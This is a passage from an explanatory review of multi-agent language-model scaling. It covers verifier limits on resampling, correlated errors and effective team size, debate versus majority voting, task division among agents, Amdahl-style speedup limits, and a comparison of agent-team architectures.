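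Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested how much repeated attempts can improve results on short programming tasks. They used each benchmark's original tests as the verifier and a much larger set of hidden tests to determine which programs were correct. For example, one program that was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list also turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers. Programs that passed the original tests were more often wrong when they came from weaker models. Several models could therefore never match a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited attempts.

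Iyengar reports that, on the same kind of task, tests accepted 31% of GPT-4o's wrong programs but only 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a much weaker model. This is compatible with the previous finding. A strong model's wrong programs are more often nearly correct, so more of them pass the tests, but it writes so few wrong programs that most of its passing programs are still correct.

More attempts can do harm when a wrong answer is worse than no answer. Stroebl and colleagues scored each correct program as 1 and each accepted but faulty one as -4. The best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in the comparison, even with no penalty for computing. Their calculation stops at the first program that passes, and the tasks still unsolved after a few attempts are the most likely to produce a faulty program that passes.

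Using language models as judges does not remove the ceiling. Iyengar examined 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems and found that a third of them fooled at least six of eight judges. Asking for nine verdicts instead of one and taking the majority changed the success rate by at most 0.3 points. On GPQA, where fewer wrong answers fooled most of the judges, the same change added 4.8 points with 64 attempts. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that automatic grades for mathematics stayed above manual ones however many attempts the system made.

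These limits tend to appear early. Sarkar and Baichoo examined 185 sets of answers with verifier scores and found that the median curve was within about 3 points of its best accuracy by the tenth answer. A verifier can also be too strict. When Iyengar applied one to single attempts by a software agent on SWE-bench Verified, the share of issues fixed fell from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected correct fixes and there was no second attempt to replace them. The best policy accepted every fix when there was one attempt, applied a lenient threshold with two, and became stricter from four upwards.

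## Shared errors and debate among agents

Condorcet's theorem and the formulas for repeated attempts assume that agents err independently. Copies of one model have the same weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training, and usually the same prompt. They differ only because they choose each token randomly. Every copy has any misconception that the model picked up in training.

### Why copies of one model err together

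*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) measures how much of a model's error is common to all its copies. Fifteen models gave 2.5 million answers to 529 Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates, such as how much coffee people drink at a conference. The paper splits each error into the model's average error on that problem, which all its copies share, and a remainder that varies from one answer to the next.

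For the median model, the part of the error that all copies share made up about 91% of the variance in errors. Averaging the answers of 30 copies removes most of the rest but none of the shared part, so it reduced the error by only 1.7%. If the copies had been right on average on every problem, averaging would have reduced the error by 74% to 79%.

The copies had not yet communicated, but they shared an error. Once the researchers subtracted it, one copy's deviation barely predicted another's, just as tosses of a bent coin share a bias but are otherwise independent. Repeated attempts by Llama-3-8B-Instruct also share errors, since it almost never solves some maths problems however often it tries.

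Agents can also share errors that come from a common source. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) models agents that all read the same document and separates mistakes in the document from mistakes in reading it. Adding independent readers averages out the misreadings, but the document's own mistakes remain. If the agents run on the same model, some of the misreadings remain too.

### Effective team size

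Suppose that N agents each estimate a quantity, that each estimate has variance σ², and that any two agents' errors have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is the sum of N variances (σ² each) and N(N − 1) covariances (ρσ² each), divided by N². This simplifies to

(σ² / N) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

The average of M independent estimates has variance σ²/M. Setting the two equal and solving for M gives the effective team size:

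M = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Leslie Kish's 1965 book *Survey Sampling* uses the same correction for survey respondents who resemble one another. With ρ = 0.5, ten agents are equivalent to 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8, independent ones. Adding ninety more raises this only to 100 / 50.5, or just under 2. As N grows, the effective team size approaches 1/ρ. For the Fermi problems, where ρ is 0.906, thirty copies are equivalent to 1.10 independent agents.

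Effective team size describes variance and does not directly determine how accurate a vote will be. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) uses a simple model of correlated voters, who are all right or all wrong together with probability ρ and otherwise vote independently. If 101 agents are each right 60% of the time and ρ = 0.5, the majority is right 60% of the time when they vote together and 98% when they vote independently, or 79% overall. Their effective team size is just under 2, but two independent agents would be right only 60% of the time if a coin toss settled ties.

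### The Ringelmann study

Bertalanič and Fortuna asked how correlation changes as a team grows. They assumed that it follows a power law, ρ = cN^(−β), where c sets the level of correlation and β sets how fast it falls with team size. Putting this into the formula above and dividing by N gives R(N), the effective team size as a share of the actual one:

R(N) = 1 / (1 + c(N − 1)N^(−β))

The value of β decides which of three regimes a team is in. For c = 0.5, the effective team sizes are:

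| β | Regime | 10 agents | 100 agents | Very large teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Hard ceiling | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | Sublinear | 4.1 | 16.8 | About 2√N |
| 1 | Linear | 6.9 | 66.9 | Two-thirds of N |

They tested teams of 1 to 30 agents on multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU-Hard), GPQA's science questions and maths word problems (GSM-Hard). Each agent answered alone and then revised its answer twice, under one of three conditions:

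- In debate, it read the other agents' latest answers.
- In self-correction, it read its own latest answer in their place.
- In the placebo condition, it read answers to unrelated questions, of about the same length.

Six models and one mixed team gave 44 configurations in total, though not every model was run on every test. The curve fitted all 44 closely, with an R² of at least 0.97. For the three main models, curves fitted to teams of two, three and five agents predicted the effective size of larger teams with an average error of 5% to 12%.

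The researchers counted effective agents by the variety of a team's final answers. A team that agrees completely counts as 1, and one that splits evenly between two answers counts as 2. With the small model Qwen2.5-7B, debating teams had a ceiling of about 1.2 effective agents on both multiple-choice tests and about 1.8 on the maths problems. On the maths problems, thirty agents counted as 6.1 under self-correction and 6.4 under the placebo. Reading other agents' answers to the same problem made a team's answers more alike, but extra text alone did not.

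Much of the variety that debate removed was among wrong answers, and losing it hardly affected accuracy, since debate still scored within 3 points of self-correction. But thirty debating agents used roughly 13 times as many input tokens on these problems as thirty self-correcting ones, because each had to read the responses of 29 others. The prompt asked for the answer before the reasoning, so agents had no written reasoning to draw on when they first answered, which may be why answering again helped so much.

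### What the law cannot show

Most of the models were small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the strongest, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was only tested alone. The tasks were short questions, and the agents had no tools, roles or verifier. Debaters saw at most 120 tokens of each peer's response, too little to follow a long argument.

The measure also counts agreement on a right answer as redundancy, so a team whose agents were always right would count as 1 effective agent. Qwen3-8B alone answered 87% of the exam questions correctly, and five debating copies of it counted as 1.02 effective agents.

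A positive c also keeps ρ positive and the effective team size below N, so the law cannot represent a superlinear gain. Bertalanič and Fortuna describe β above 1 as "super-linear" in one passage, but their proof shows that such a team's effective size only gets closer to N. The law therefore misses cases where agents have complementary knowledge. For example, two agents that each know a different half of a safe's combination can open it only together. No positive c describes what they gain by talking, because each has part of the answer rather than a noisy estimate of all of it.

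### How a debate runs

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) describes the usual debate procedure. Each agent first answers the question alone. In each later round, every agent receives the question again with the previous round's responses, and the agents write new answers at the same time. After a fixed number of rounds, a vote picks the final answer. In some versions, each agent sees only a few of the other agents' responses, or one central agent reads all the responses and writes the update.

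Suppose five agents count how often the digit 7 appears in the numbers from 1 to 100. Three say 19 because they count 77 once, and two say 20, the correct answer. A vote at this point gives 19. In the next round, an agent that said 19 may read that 77 contains two sevens and switch to 20, but an agent that said 20 may switch to 19 because it is outnumbered.

Du, Li and colleagues introduced this kind of debate in 2023 and reported that it improved factual accuracy and reasoning. Other researchers then tried it on maths, programming and common-sense questions, according to *Minority Sentinel* (2026). But a debate usually ends in a vote, so it can beat a single agent even if the discussion adds nothing.

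### Debate compared with a vote

Choi and colleagues separated the two by taking a vote before any discussion. They ran five agents on seven tests, with three forms of debate that each lasted two, three or five rounds. These are the average accuracies:

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Best of the nine debates | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

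Voting without debate improved accuracy more than debate did, and longer debates mostly did worse than two-round ones. For Qwen, the gap between voting and the best debate comes from a single arithmetic test, on which the vote scored 99%, the debate 76%, and an agent working alone 81%. On the other six tests, the vote averaged 73.2% and that debate 73.4%. For Llama, the vote stays about 2 points ahead without the arithmetic test. Even the vote's gain is far from superlinear, since five agents made Llama 1.17 times as accurate as one, an exponent of 0.10.

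To explain the result, Choi and colleagues model an agent's belief as an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each possible answer. The agent answers by drawing a ball at random, and it adds a ball of the matching colour for each response it reads. Suppose every urn holds three balls for the right answer and two for a wrong one. Reading a right answer raises the share of balls for the right answer to 4/6, and reading a wrong one lowers it to 3/6. Peers are right 60% of the time, so the expected share after one reading is 0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.6, the same as before.

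Discussion can move an individual agent toward or away from the correct answer, but it leaves the agents' average accuracy unchanged. Mathematicians call a process like this a martingale. Average accuracy was indeed almost flat across rounds in the experiments. Discussion also makes the agents more alike, so the final vote combines fewer independent answers.

Agents sometimes abandon right answers when most of their peers disagree. Bertalanič and Fortuna measured this in debates among ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B. When most of its peers were wrong, an agent with the right answer adopted theirs 60% of the time on exam questions and 24% on maths problems. Wrong agents facing a right majority switched more often, 89% and 79% of the time, so on balance the agents improved. But thirty debating agents all settled on the same wrong answer on 26% of the maths problems, compared with 3% under self-correction,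 and voting cannot correct an error that every agent shares. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) reports a similar pattern in logical reasoning, where weaker models in particular tended to defer to a wrong majority.

Choi and colleagues estimated how much debate loses when agents abandon correct answers by simulating an idealised debate, in which an agent that reaches the right answer keeps it. Qwen's average rose to as much as 83.6%. This method requires the answer key and lets every agent try several times with a perfect check, so it overstates what discussion could achieve. Two practical versions, which favoured answers that matched the majority, came close to the plain vote but did not beat it.

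### When agents can recognise a right answer

In the urn model, agents count their peers' answers without judging the arguments, so the model leaves out the main reason to hold a debate, which is that agents can learn from each other's arguments. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts the model's result with a theorem by Hu and colleagues, in which agents learn from what their peers write. Under the theorem's assumptions, debate can beat a vote if at least one agent starts with a response that fits the truth better than the alternatives.

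Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, divide questions into those where the first vote is right, those where the vote is wrong but some agent has the right answer, and those where no agent has it. Debate beats the vote if it gains more correct answers in the last two groups than it loses in the first. In a hypothetical set of 100 questions, these groups contain 70, 12 and 18 questions. A debate that corrects 6 of the 12, solves 1 of the 18 and gets 3 of the 70 wrong answers 4 more questions correctly than the vote. If it corrects only 2 of the 12, still solves 1 of the 18 and gets 5 of the 70 wrong, it answers 2 fewer correctly.

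They then tested whether agents respond to the quality of an argument or only to the number of peers behind it. They showed an agent correct or incorrect reasoning of equal length, after removing every mention of the answer it led to. The right answer was more likely after the correct reasoning in all four combinations of model and test, an effect the urn model cannot represent. In the weakest case, the odds of the right answer were about seven times as high after the correct reasoning as after the incorrect reasoning.

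The resulting gains in accuracy were modest. With Qwen3-4B, ordinary debate among four agents averaged 74.8% over eight tests, while a vote over 20 answers with a comparable budget averaged 71.6%. Most of the difference comes from one test of 60 questions about morality, where debate scored 50% and voting 30%. On the other seven tests, debate averaged 78.3% and voting 77.5%. With OLMo-3-7B, debate scored 60.1% and voting 58.2%. Zhao and colleagues do not conclude that debate is generally better than voting.

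Legal questions can have answers that are hard to find but easy to recognise. In a case from *L-MAD* (2026), a model working alone missed an exception in a statute. When three agents debated the case, one pointed out the exception, the other two agreed, and the team answered correctly.

Agents probably have less to recognise in rough estimates. When Fortuna and Bertalanič had teams of five debate the Fermi problems, the spread of their answers fell by 93%, but the error the agents shared did not change. The team's error was 2.1% lower than that of one agent's first answer, at fifteen times the cost. In a second set of runs, agents that reread only their own answers did at least as well as agents that debated. A software fault garbled the peers' numbers shown to some agents, but excluding the affected teams did not change the result for teams whose agents all used the same model.

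### Mixing models

Combining models from different companies may only partly remove the errors that copies of one model share, because different models often choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Helm, a public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

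After accounting for other factors, two models from the same company agreed on errors only slightly more often than two from different companies, by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on the other leaderboard. More accurate models agreed more, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key, because two models that both give the true answer would then count as sharing an error. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may share errors more often or less often.

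In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama judged how questions in prediction markets had turned out, and the correlations between their errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69. By the formula for effective team size, the average correlation of about 0.6 makes the three models equivalent to 1.4 independent ones. On the Fermi problems, the correlation between different models was 0.59. At that correlation, thirty agents are equivalent to 1.65 independent ones, compared with 1.10 when all thirty are copies of one model.

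Mixed teams can make some use of this difference. When Fortuna and Bertalanič combined five models of similar accuracy, the team's error was 6.6% lower than the average for teams that each used only one of those models. But adding a weaker model brings in more errors as well as different ones. None of the 4,928 mixtures that Fortuna and Bertalanič tried from their 15 models did significantly better than a team made up only of the most accurate model.

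The Ringelmann study found a similar trade-off. Mixing Qwen, Llama and Ministral agents raised the fitted ceiling from about 1.2 to 1.9 effective agents on the exam questions, from 1.7 to 2.9 on maths and from 1.2 to 1.8 on GPQA. The mixed teams of thirty tested in the study reached only 1.3, 2.3 and 1.3. Mixed teams were more accurate than Qwen teams on maths but less accurate on the other two tests, though the two kinds of team did not answer exactly the same sets of questions.

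A team can also get some variety from a single model. Zhao and colleagues added small random changes to a model's weights and picked four altered copies that tended to solve different questions. Over five runs, debates among these copies scored 1 to 2 percentage points higher on average than ordinary debates.

Another option is to give each agent different information. In the mathematical model in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026), a team of three forecasters who each read the same number of documents has 17% lower error variance if their documents differ.

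Shaw, in *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?*, describes an experiment at NTT Research in which each agent saw one piece of a hidden flag and the group had to name the country. Teams of eight that combined GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, both from OpenAI, did better than teams of either model alone. In a test of group size, accuracy peaked at 16 agents and was lower at 64 and 128. In one run, 16 agents agreed on the right country, while a group of 64 split between two. The extra pieces of flag added support for both the right country and a rival.

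## Dividing a task among agents

In the flag experiment, each agent held different evidence, but all of them had to answer the same question. Agents can also divide the task into parts. This avoids duplicating work, but an agent has to combine the results, and the task may not divide into independent parts.

### A lead agent and its workers

Suppose a user asks whether a company's planned merger will close this year. A lead agent, often called an orchestrator, splits the question and writes a brief for each worker. One worker reads the news and regulators' statements, another reads the company's official filings, and a third looks at how the merger would affect operations. Each worker starts with only its brief, runs its own searches and sends back a page of findings. The lead reads the pages, asks for more if the budget allows, and writes the answer. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*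 describes teams that split financial questions in much this way.

The team loses information at every handover. Suppose one worker reads in the filings that a lender can withdraw if the merger has not closed by June, and another reads in the news that a regulator has postponed its decision until August. Together, these facts mean the merger will probably fail. But the first worker has no reason to think the June date matters, and if it leaves the date out of its summary, the lead can't connect the two facts. A single agent that had read everything would have both, as long as they still fitted in its context window.

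### A pipeline

In a pipeline, the agents work one after another. For example, one drafts a report, the next checks it and a third shortens it. If each agent sees only the latest version, later agents cannot recover anything that an earlier one dropped. A detail with a 95% chance of surviving each handover has a 66% chance of surviving eight. Passing on the full history avoids this but gives the agents more to read.

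Revision also corrects mistakes, and a simple model shows how far that can go. Let each agent correct a wrong answer with probability r and spoil a right one with probability b. If a share q of answers is right before a revision, the share afterwards is

q(1 − b) + (1 − q)r

With r = 0.2 and b = 0.05, a pipeline that starts at 60% rises to 65%, then 69%, and approaches r / (r + b), which is 80%. A pipeline that starts at 90% falls towards the same limit. Extra agents therefore help only if the first draft is below this limit. Even then the gain is small. The pipeline that starts at 60% improves by at most a factor of 1.33, however many agents are added.

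### Amdahl's law

Speed is the more natural thing to expect from dividing a job, and computer engineers have a formula for the limit. Let p be the share of the work that can run in parallel. The remaining 1 − p takes the same time with any number of agents, while the parallel part takes p/N. Amdahl's law gives the speedup for a job of fixed size:

S(N) = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

Suppose a job takes one agent ten hours. If 90% of it can run in parallel, five agents need one hour for the serial part and 1.8 hours for the rest, so they finish 3.6 times as fast. Adding more agents can't shorten the serial hour, so the speedup can never exceed 10. If only 50% can run in parallel, five agents need six hours, a speedup of 1.7, and the limit for any number of agents is 2.

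Formalising a long proof, such as that of Fermat's Last Theorem, can be done mostly in parallel, because a proof checker can accept each lemma separately. Debugging is often more serial, since what to try next depends on the result of the last test.

Gustafson's law covers the case where a larger team takes on a larger job. If a team of N agents spends a share p of its time on parallel work, it does (1 − p) + pN times as much work as one agent would in the same time. For five agents and p = 0.9, that is 4.6 times as much. This is higher than Amdahl's figure, but neither formula can exceed N.

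### Adding the cost of coordination

Both laws assume that agents can work together for free. Neil Gunther's Universal Scalability Law adds a term for the time they spend keeping up with one another:

S(N) = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N + κ(N − 1))

Here κ is the delay that each additional agent causes, as a share of the time one agent would need for the whole job. In the ten-hour job, κ = 0.01 means six minutes for every colleague. The p/N term shrinks as the team grows and the κ term increases, so speed peaks at N = √(p/κ) and then falls. For κ = 0.01, the speedups are:

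| Agents | 90% parallel, free coordination | 90% parallel, κ = 0.01 | 50% parallel, free coordination | 50% parallel, κ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Infinitely many | 10 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The more parallel job finishes fastest with nine or ten agents, and the other with seven. With a hundred agents, both jobs take longer than with one.

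A lead agent reduces the number of channels between agents. Ten agents who all talk to one another need 45 channels, while a lead with nine workers needs nine. This saves tokens, but the lead still has to read nine reports, so its reading time grows with the team.

Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, looked for a turning point in team size by having teams of 1 to 32 agents build eight web applications. Tokens per agent fell as the team grew to about eight agents and rose after that, while total tokens rose throughout. They call eight agents the optimum, which is hard to accept because an agent with less to do uses fewer tokens whether or not the team is efficient. The rise beyond eight agents is more informative, because it means that total tokens were then growing faster than the team, as they would if agents used more and more tokens to coordinate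 with one another. This part of the study doesn't measure speed or quality, so it can't show which team size is best for either.

### Speed tests with one to five agents

Mieczkowski and colleagues tested Amdahl's law by giving teams of one to five agents sets of 20 small programming tasks, which involved writing a maths library, analysing simulated data or drawing a picture in code. All the agents in a team ran on the same model, either Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2. In the most parallel version, 18 of the 20 tasks were independent of one another. In the mixed version, 10 were independent and 10 formed a chain, and in the most serial version, 16 depended on others. The parallel fraction p was therefore 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, for which Amdahl's law allows five agents speedups of up to 3.6, 1.7 and 1.2.

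When the researchers assigned the tasks in advance, the speedups followed the predicted order. On the most parallel version, a typical speedup was 2.19, below the limit for most team sizes. GPT-5.2 and Gemini accounted for most of the shortfall, and Claude's results were not significantly below the limit. The most serial version gained almost nothing from extra agents.

Teams that had to divide the tasks among themselves had a median speedup of 0.88, compared with 1.36 for teams with assigned tasks, so the typical self-organising team was slower than one agent. Agents edited the same file at the same time and overwrote each other's changes, or started on a function before a teammate had written the one it depended on. Self-organising teams had a median of 19 failed tests along the way, compared with 4 for teams with assigned tasks. *Stanford HAI's AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* similarly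 reports that the best coding agents lost nearly half their capability when two of them shared the work.

Fixed assignments also have a weakness, because all the agents have to wait for the slowest one. The median wait in each round was 2.64 seconds with assigned tasks and 1.42 seconds in self-organising teams, where a fast agent could pick up whatever was left. On tasks this small, the wait did much less harm than the conflicts.

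The gain in speed was often small relative to the extra tokens used. On the most serial version, teams with assigned tasks used 5.83 times as many tokens on average as one agent and worked 1.13 times as fast. Across all three versions, these teams' token use and speed grew by about the same factor in the median run. In self-organising teams, token use rose with team size, but speed did not.

Mieczkowski and colleagues published the study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November 2026. In the abstract, they say team scaling follows the classical laws of distributed computing, a firmer claim than in the March preprint. The speed tests support a slightly weaker claim. Amdahl's law ranked the three kinds of task correctly and gave a sensible upper limit on speedup, but how close a team came to that limit depended on the model.

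### Superlinear speedup in ordinary computers

Amdahl's law caps speedup at N on N processors, but engineers sometimes measure more. This is usually because each added processor brings its own cache, a small memory that is much faster than main memory. Suppose a job repeatedly reads the same 32 megabytes, and each processor has 8 megabytes of cache. A single processor finds a quarter of the data in its cache. If a read from main memory takes five times as long as one from cache, its average read takes 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 5 = 4 units of time. Four processors that each handle a quarter of the data find all of it in cache, so every read takes 1 unit. Reads are four times as fast and four processors share them, so the job runs 16 times as fast.

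This speedup is real, but half the explanation is that four processors have four times as much cache. A single processor with 32 megabytes of cache would also run the job four times as fast. Sometimes a programmer can get the same effect by reordering the job so that one processor finishes all its work on the first 8 megabytes before loading the next. Four processors are only about four times as fast as that improved single-processor program.

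Splitting a search can also produce a superlinear speedup by luck. If an item sits just past the middle of a list, two searchers who split the list find it immediately, while a lone searcher must go through the whole first half. But the item is just as likely to be at the start of the list, where a lone searcher also finds it immediately. Averaged over every place the item could be, two searchers take half as long as one.

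### Does a context window act like a cache?

A context window, like a cache, holds a limited amount of data. A job that involves reading three million tokens overflows a one-million-token window, but if five agents split the job evenly, each agent's 600,000 tokens fit. If the overflow slows a single agent, the five could finish more than five times as fast.

Dividing a task also reduces how much text the model has to read. An agent's harness normally sends the whole context to the model at every step, so if each step adds c tokens, the model reads about cT²/2 tokens over T steps. If five agents take T/5 steps each, the model reads about cT²/50 tokens for each agent, or cT²/10 in total, which is a fifth as much. In practice, the saving in money or time is smaller because model providers store earlier text and charge less for rereading it, and because the number of output tokens stays the same.

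But a lone agent can reorder its work just as a programmer can. It can finish one part, write down the result, clear its context window and start the next part. If the parts are independent, this gives it both advantages of the team, and five agents should again be no more than about five times as fast. If the parts depend on one another, the team has to pass the missing facts between windows, as with the lender's June deadline.

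A convincing test would need three arms: one agent that keeps everything in a single context, one agent that takes a fresh context for each part, and a team of N agents. If the team were more than N times as fast as the first agent but at most N times as fast as the second, the context window would be the cause. Mieczkowski and colleagues' twenty short tasks probably fit in one window, so their experiment could not have shown the effect. Superlinear speedup from context windows remains a reasonable but untested hypothesis.

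### Gains on divisible tasks, losses on sequential ones

The largest controlled comparison of team structures is *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published under a new title, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026)*. It covers 260 configurations, each a combination of a model, a benchmark and one of five architectures:

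- a single agent;
- independent agents, whose outputs the system simply joins together at the end, without a vote;
- a centralised team, with a lead and workers;
- a decentralised team, whose members all talk to one another;
- a hybrid, with a lead and some direct contact between workers.

The nine models ranged from GPT-5 nano to GPT-5, with others from Google and Anthropic. These are the average success rates on the six benchmarks:

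| Benchmark | Kind of task | One agent | Centralised team | Best kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | 63.1% (centralised) |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7% (decentralised) |
| Workbench | Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% (decentralised) |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line work | 34.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% (independent) |
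| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software | 52.2% | 50.6% | 51.1% (hybrid) |
| PlanCraft | Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 34.6% (hybrid) |

Using a team lowered the score by an average of 0.3% across all benchmarks and kinds of team. That average includes an 81% improvement on financial analysis and a 70% drop for independent agents on PlanCraft.

Records of the runs illustrate this contrast. In PlanCraft, a single agent made a diorite wall by looking up the recipe, moving six blocks of diorite into the grid and crafting the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. The recipe took one lookup and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent had substantial work to do. On financial questions, by contrast, a single agent worked through news and filings in turn and covered them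 in too little depth, while a team could examine each thoroughly.

Even the financial result is sublinear in the number of agents, because the score grew by a factor of 1.8 and any team has at least two members. On this benchmark, no team of three or more could have shown a superlinear gain in success rate, because one agent already succeeded 34.9% of the time and tripling that rate would exceed 100%.

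The amount of compute needed for the gain is harder to establish. The researchers gave every architecture the same budget of reasoning tokens, but they also report that centralised teams had less than a third as many successes per thousand tokens as single agents, at almost the same average success rate. This implies that the teams used about three times as many tokens. Whether a single agent would have done as well with that much compute is a separate question.

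Effort, measured in turns per task, did grow superlinearly with the number of agents in the study. A single agent averaged 7.2 turns, a centralised team 27.7 and a hybrid team 44.3. The fitted curve has an exponent of 1.72, but it mixes the effects of team size and team structure. In teams of three, independent agents averaged 11.4 turns and decentralised ones 26.1, so some of that exponent reflects how much the agents communicated rather than how many there were.

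In a smaller test with up to nine agents, teams using Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, and decentralised teams using the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer. *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026) also found that three agents could beat five with one of its models, while larger teams always used more tokens.

### What changed when the study grew

The first version of the study had 180 configurations and four benchmarks. Adding SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench weakened several of its claims.

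The paper's main product was an equation that predicts how well a given configuration will perform. Its R², the share of variation in results that it accounts for, fell from 0.513 on the configurations used in the fitting to 0.373 on those left out. (The second figure is 0.413 with a measure of model ability based on the benchmarks themselves.) A simpler equation, with only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, reaches 0.360, so the detailed measurements of how agents coordinated add almost nothing to the prediction. The full equation still identifies the best architecture in 87% of held-out cases, but only for kinds of task used in the fitting. The paper's first version also claimed accurate predictions for new kinds of task, while the latest version describes such predictions as a challenge.

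The most quoted number from the first version of *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* was a 17.2-fold amplification of errors by independent agents. The January 2026 announcement attributed this to mistakes that cascade because nobody checks them. The latest version makes clear that 17.2 is an estimate of the extra work caused by coordination failures. The share of tasks that ended in failure rose much less, from 53% for single agents to 63% for independent ones, a factor of 1.2.

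The claim that has drawn the most attention is a threshold: once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time, adding agents stops helping. In the fitted equation, the benefit of more agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236 × P

where P is the single agent's success rate on a standardised scale. This is zero at P = 0.17, which translates to about 45%. The first coefficient is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.155, so the exact position of the threshold is uncertain too.

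The study calls this saturation its most robust finding, but the statistical evidence is weaker than that suggests. The coefficient for the single agent's success rate alone passed both of the study's stricter tests, but it is positive, which means that tasks that are easy for one agent are generally easy for teams too. The coefficient that would represent saturation (−0.236) combines the success rate with the number of agents, and it passed neither test. The averages in the table are also mixed. Decentralised teams did better than a single agent on Workbench, where the single agent already scored well above 45%, and centralised teams did worse than a single agent on Terminal-Bench, where the single agent scored below 45%.

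The threshold did better as a rule of thumb. It correctly predicted whether a team would help in 94% of 16 combinations of model and benchmark on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, though with only 20 tasks in each. In the journal version, Kim and colleagues call it "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle", which seems right.

### Longer chains

Some early results on chains and networks of agents were more encouraging. In MacNet (Qian and colleagues, 2025), work flows through a network in one direction and each agent receives only its neighbours' output. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, report that this kept the agents' contexts short, and that performance followed a logistic curve as the network grew to hundreds or thousands of agents. A logistic curve starts out nearly flat, climbs and then levels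 off. If it climbs from close to zero, it can be superlinear over part of its range, but not over the whole range. Even a rise from 10% to 100% between one agent and a thousand has an exponent of only 0.33.

Li and colleagues tested a simpler design with one to eight agents. The agents speak in turn for three rounds, each reading everything written so far, and the first agent then gives the final answer. The amount of reading grows faster than the number of agents. A team of two reads earlier responses 21 times in total, while a team of eight does so 300 times, about fourteen times as many with four times the agents.

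Li and colleagues tested small and large versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 on multiple-choice questions from six school and university subjects. The small models only got worse as the team grew. With the large models, accuracy often rose at first and then fell, but on logical reasoning Llama's accuracy dropped by 27 points between one agent and eight. On competition maths, a single agent that reasoned step by step did better than the chain of agents. They attributed this to fragmented reasoning, since no agent carries an argument from start to finish.

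To check whether longer contexts were to blame, they added neutral filler so that every team had the same amount of text to read. Qwen's accuracy on abstract algebra still rose from 61% with two agents to 73% with four, then fell to 65% with eight. They conclude that coordination caused the decline, but the sample is too small to support this. Each subject had only 17 questions, each asked three times, so these accuracies represent 31, 37 and 33 correct answers out of 51. The filler is also an imperfect control, because it is easier to ignore than disagreement from seven other agents.

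The transcripts are more persuasive evidence of how chains fail. On a question about Aristotle's idea of incontinence, which is doing something despite knowing it is wrong, two or three agents stayed on the subject. With four or five, they began to apologise to and praise one another, and one confused the concept with its opposite, self-control. With eight, enough agents repeated the right answer to outvote the mistake, which independent agents could have done with far fewer resources.

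Better organisation can recover some of these losses. In *The New Science of Managing Agents*, Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026) found that the same ten agents gained up to 13 points on a programming benchmark when the structure of the team suited the task. They also gave GPT-6.1 Sol 23 of the hardest problems from ArXivMath, a mathematics benchmark. Independent agents solved 8 (35%) and a team of four solved 13 (57%). Agents tended to stick to one line of reasoning, but a system that first explored different approaches and then assigned a team to check each promising answer solved 18 (78%).

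## Voting on each step of a long task

When agents work in sequence, each agent builds on any mistakes the previous one made. Under step-by-step voting, several agents do each small step separately, and the system moves on only when enough of them agree. In theory, this gives larger proportional gains than any other way of combining agents.

### How errors accumulate

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, and a single wrong step ruins the task. It then finishes s steps with probability p^s. The length H at which its chance of finishing has dropped to t is

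H = ln t / ln p

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that small improvements on short tests can mean large ones on long tasks. An agent with a 1% error rate per step has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without an error, and reducing the error rate to 0.1% raises that to 693 steps.

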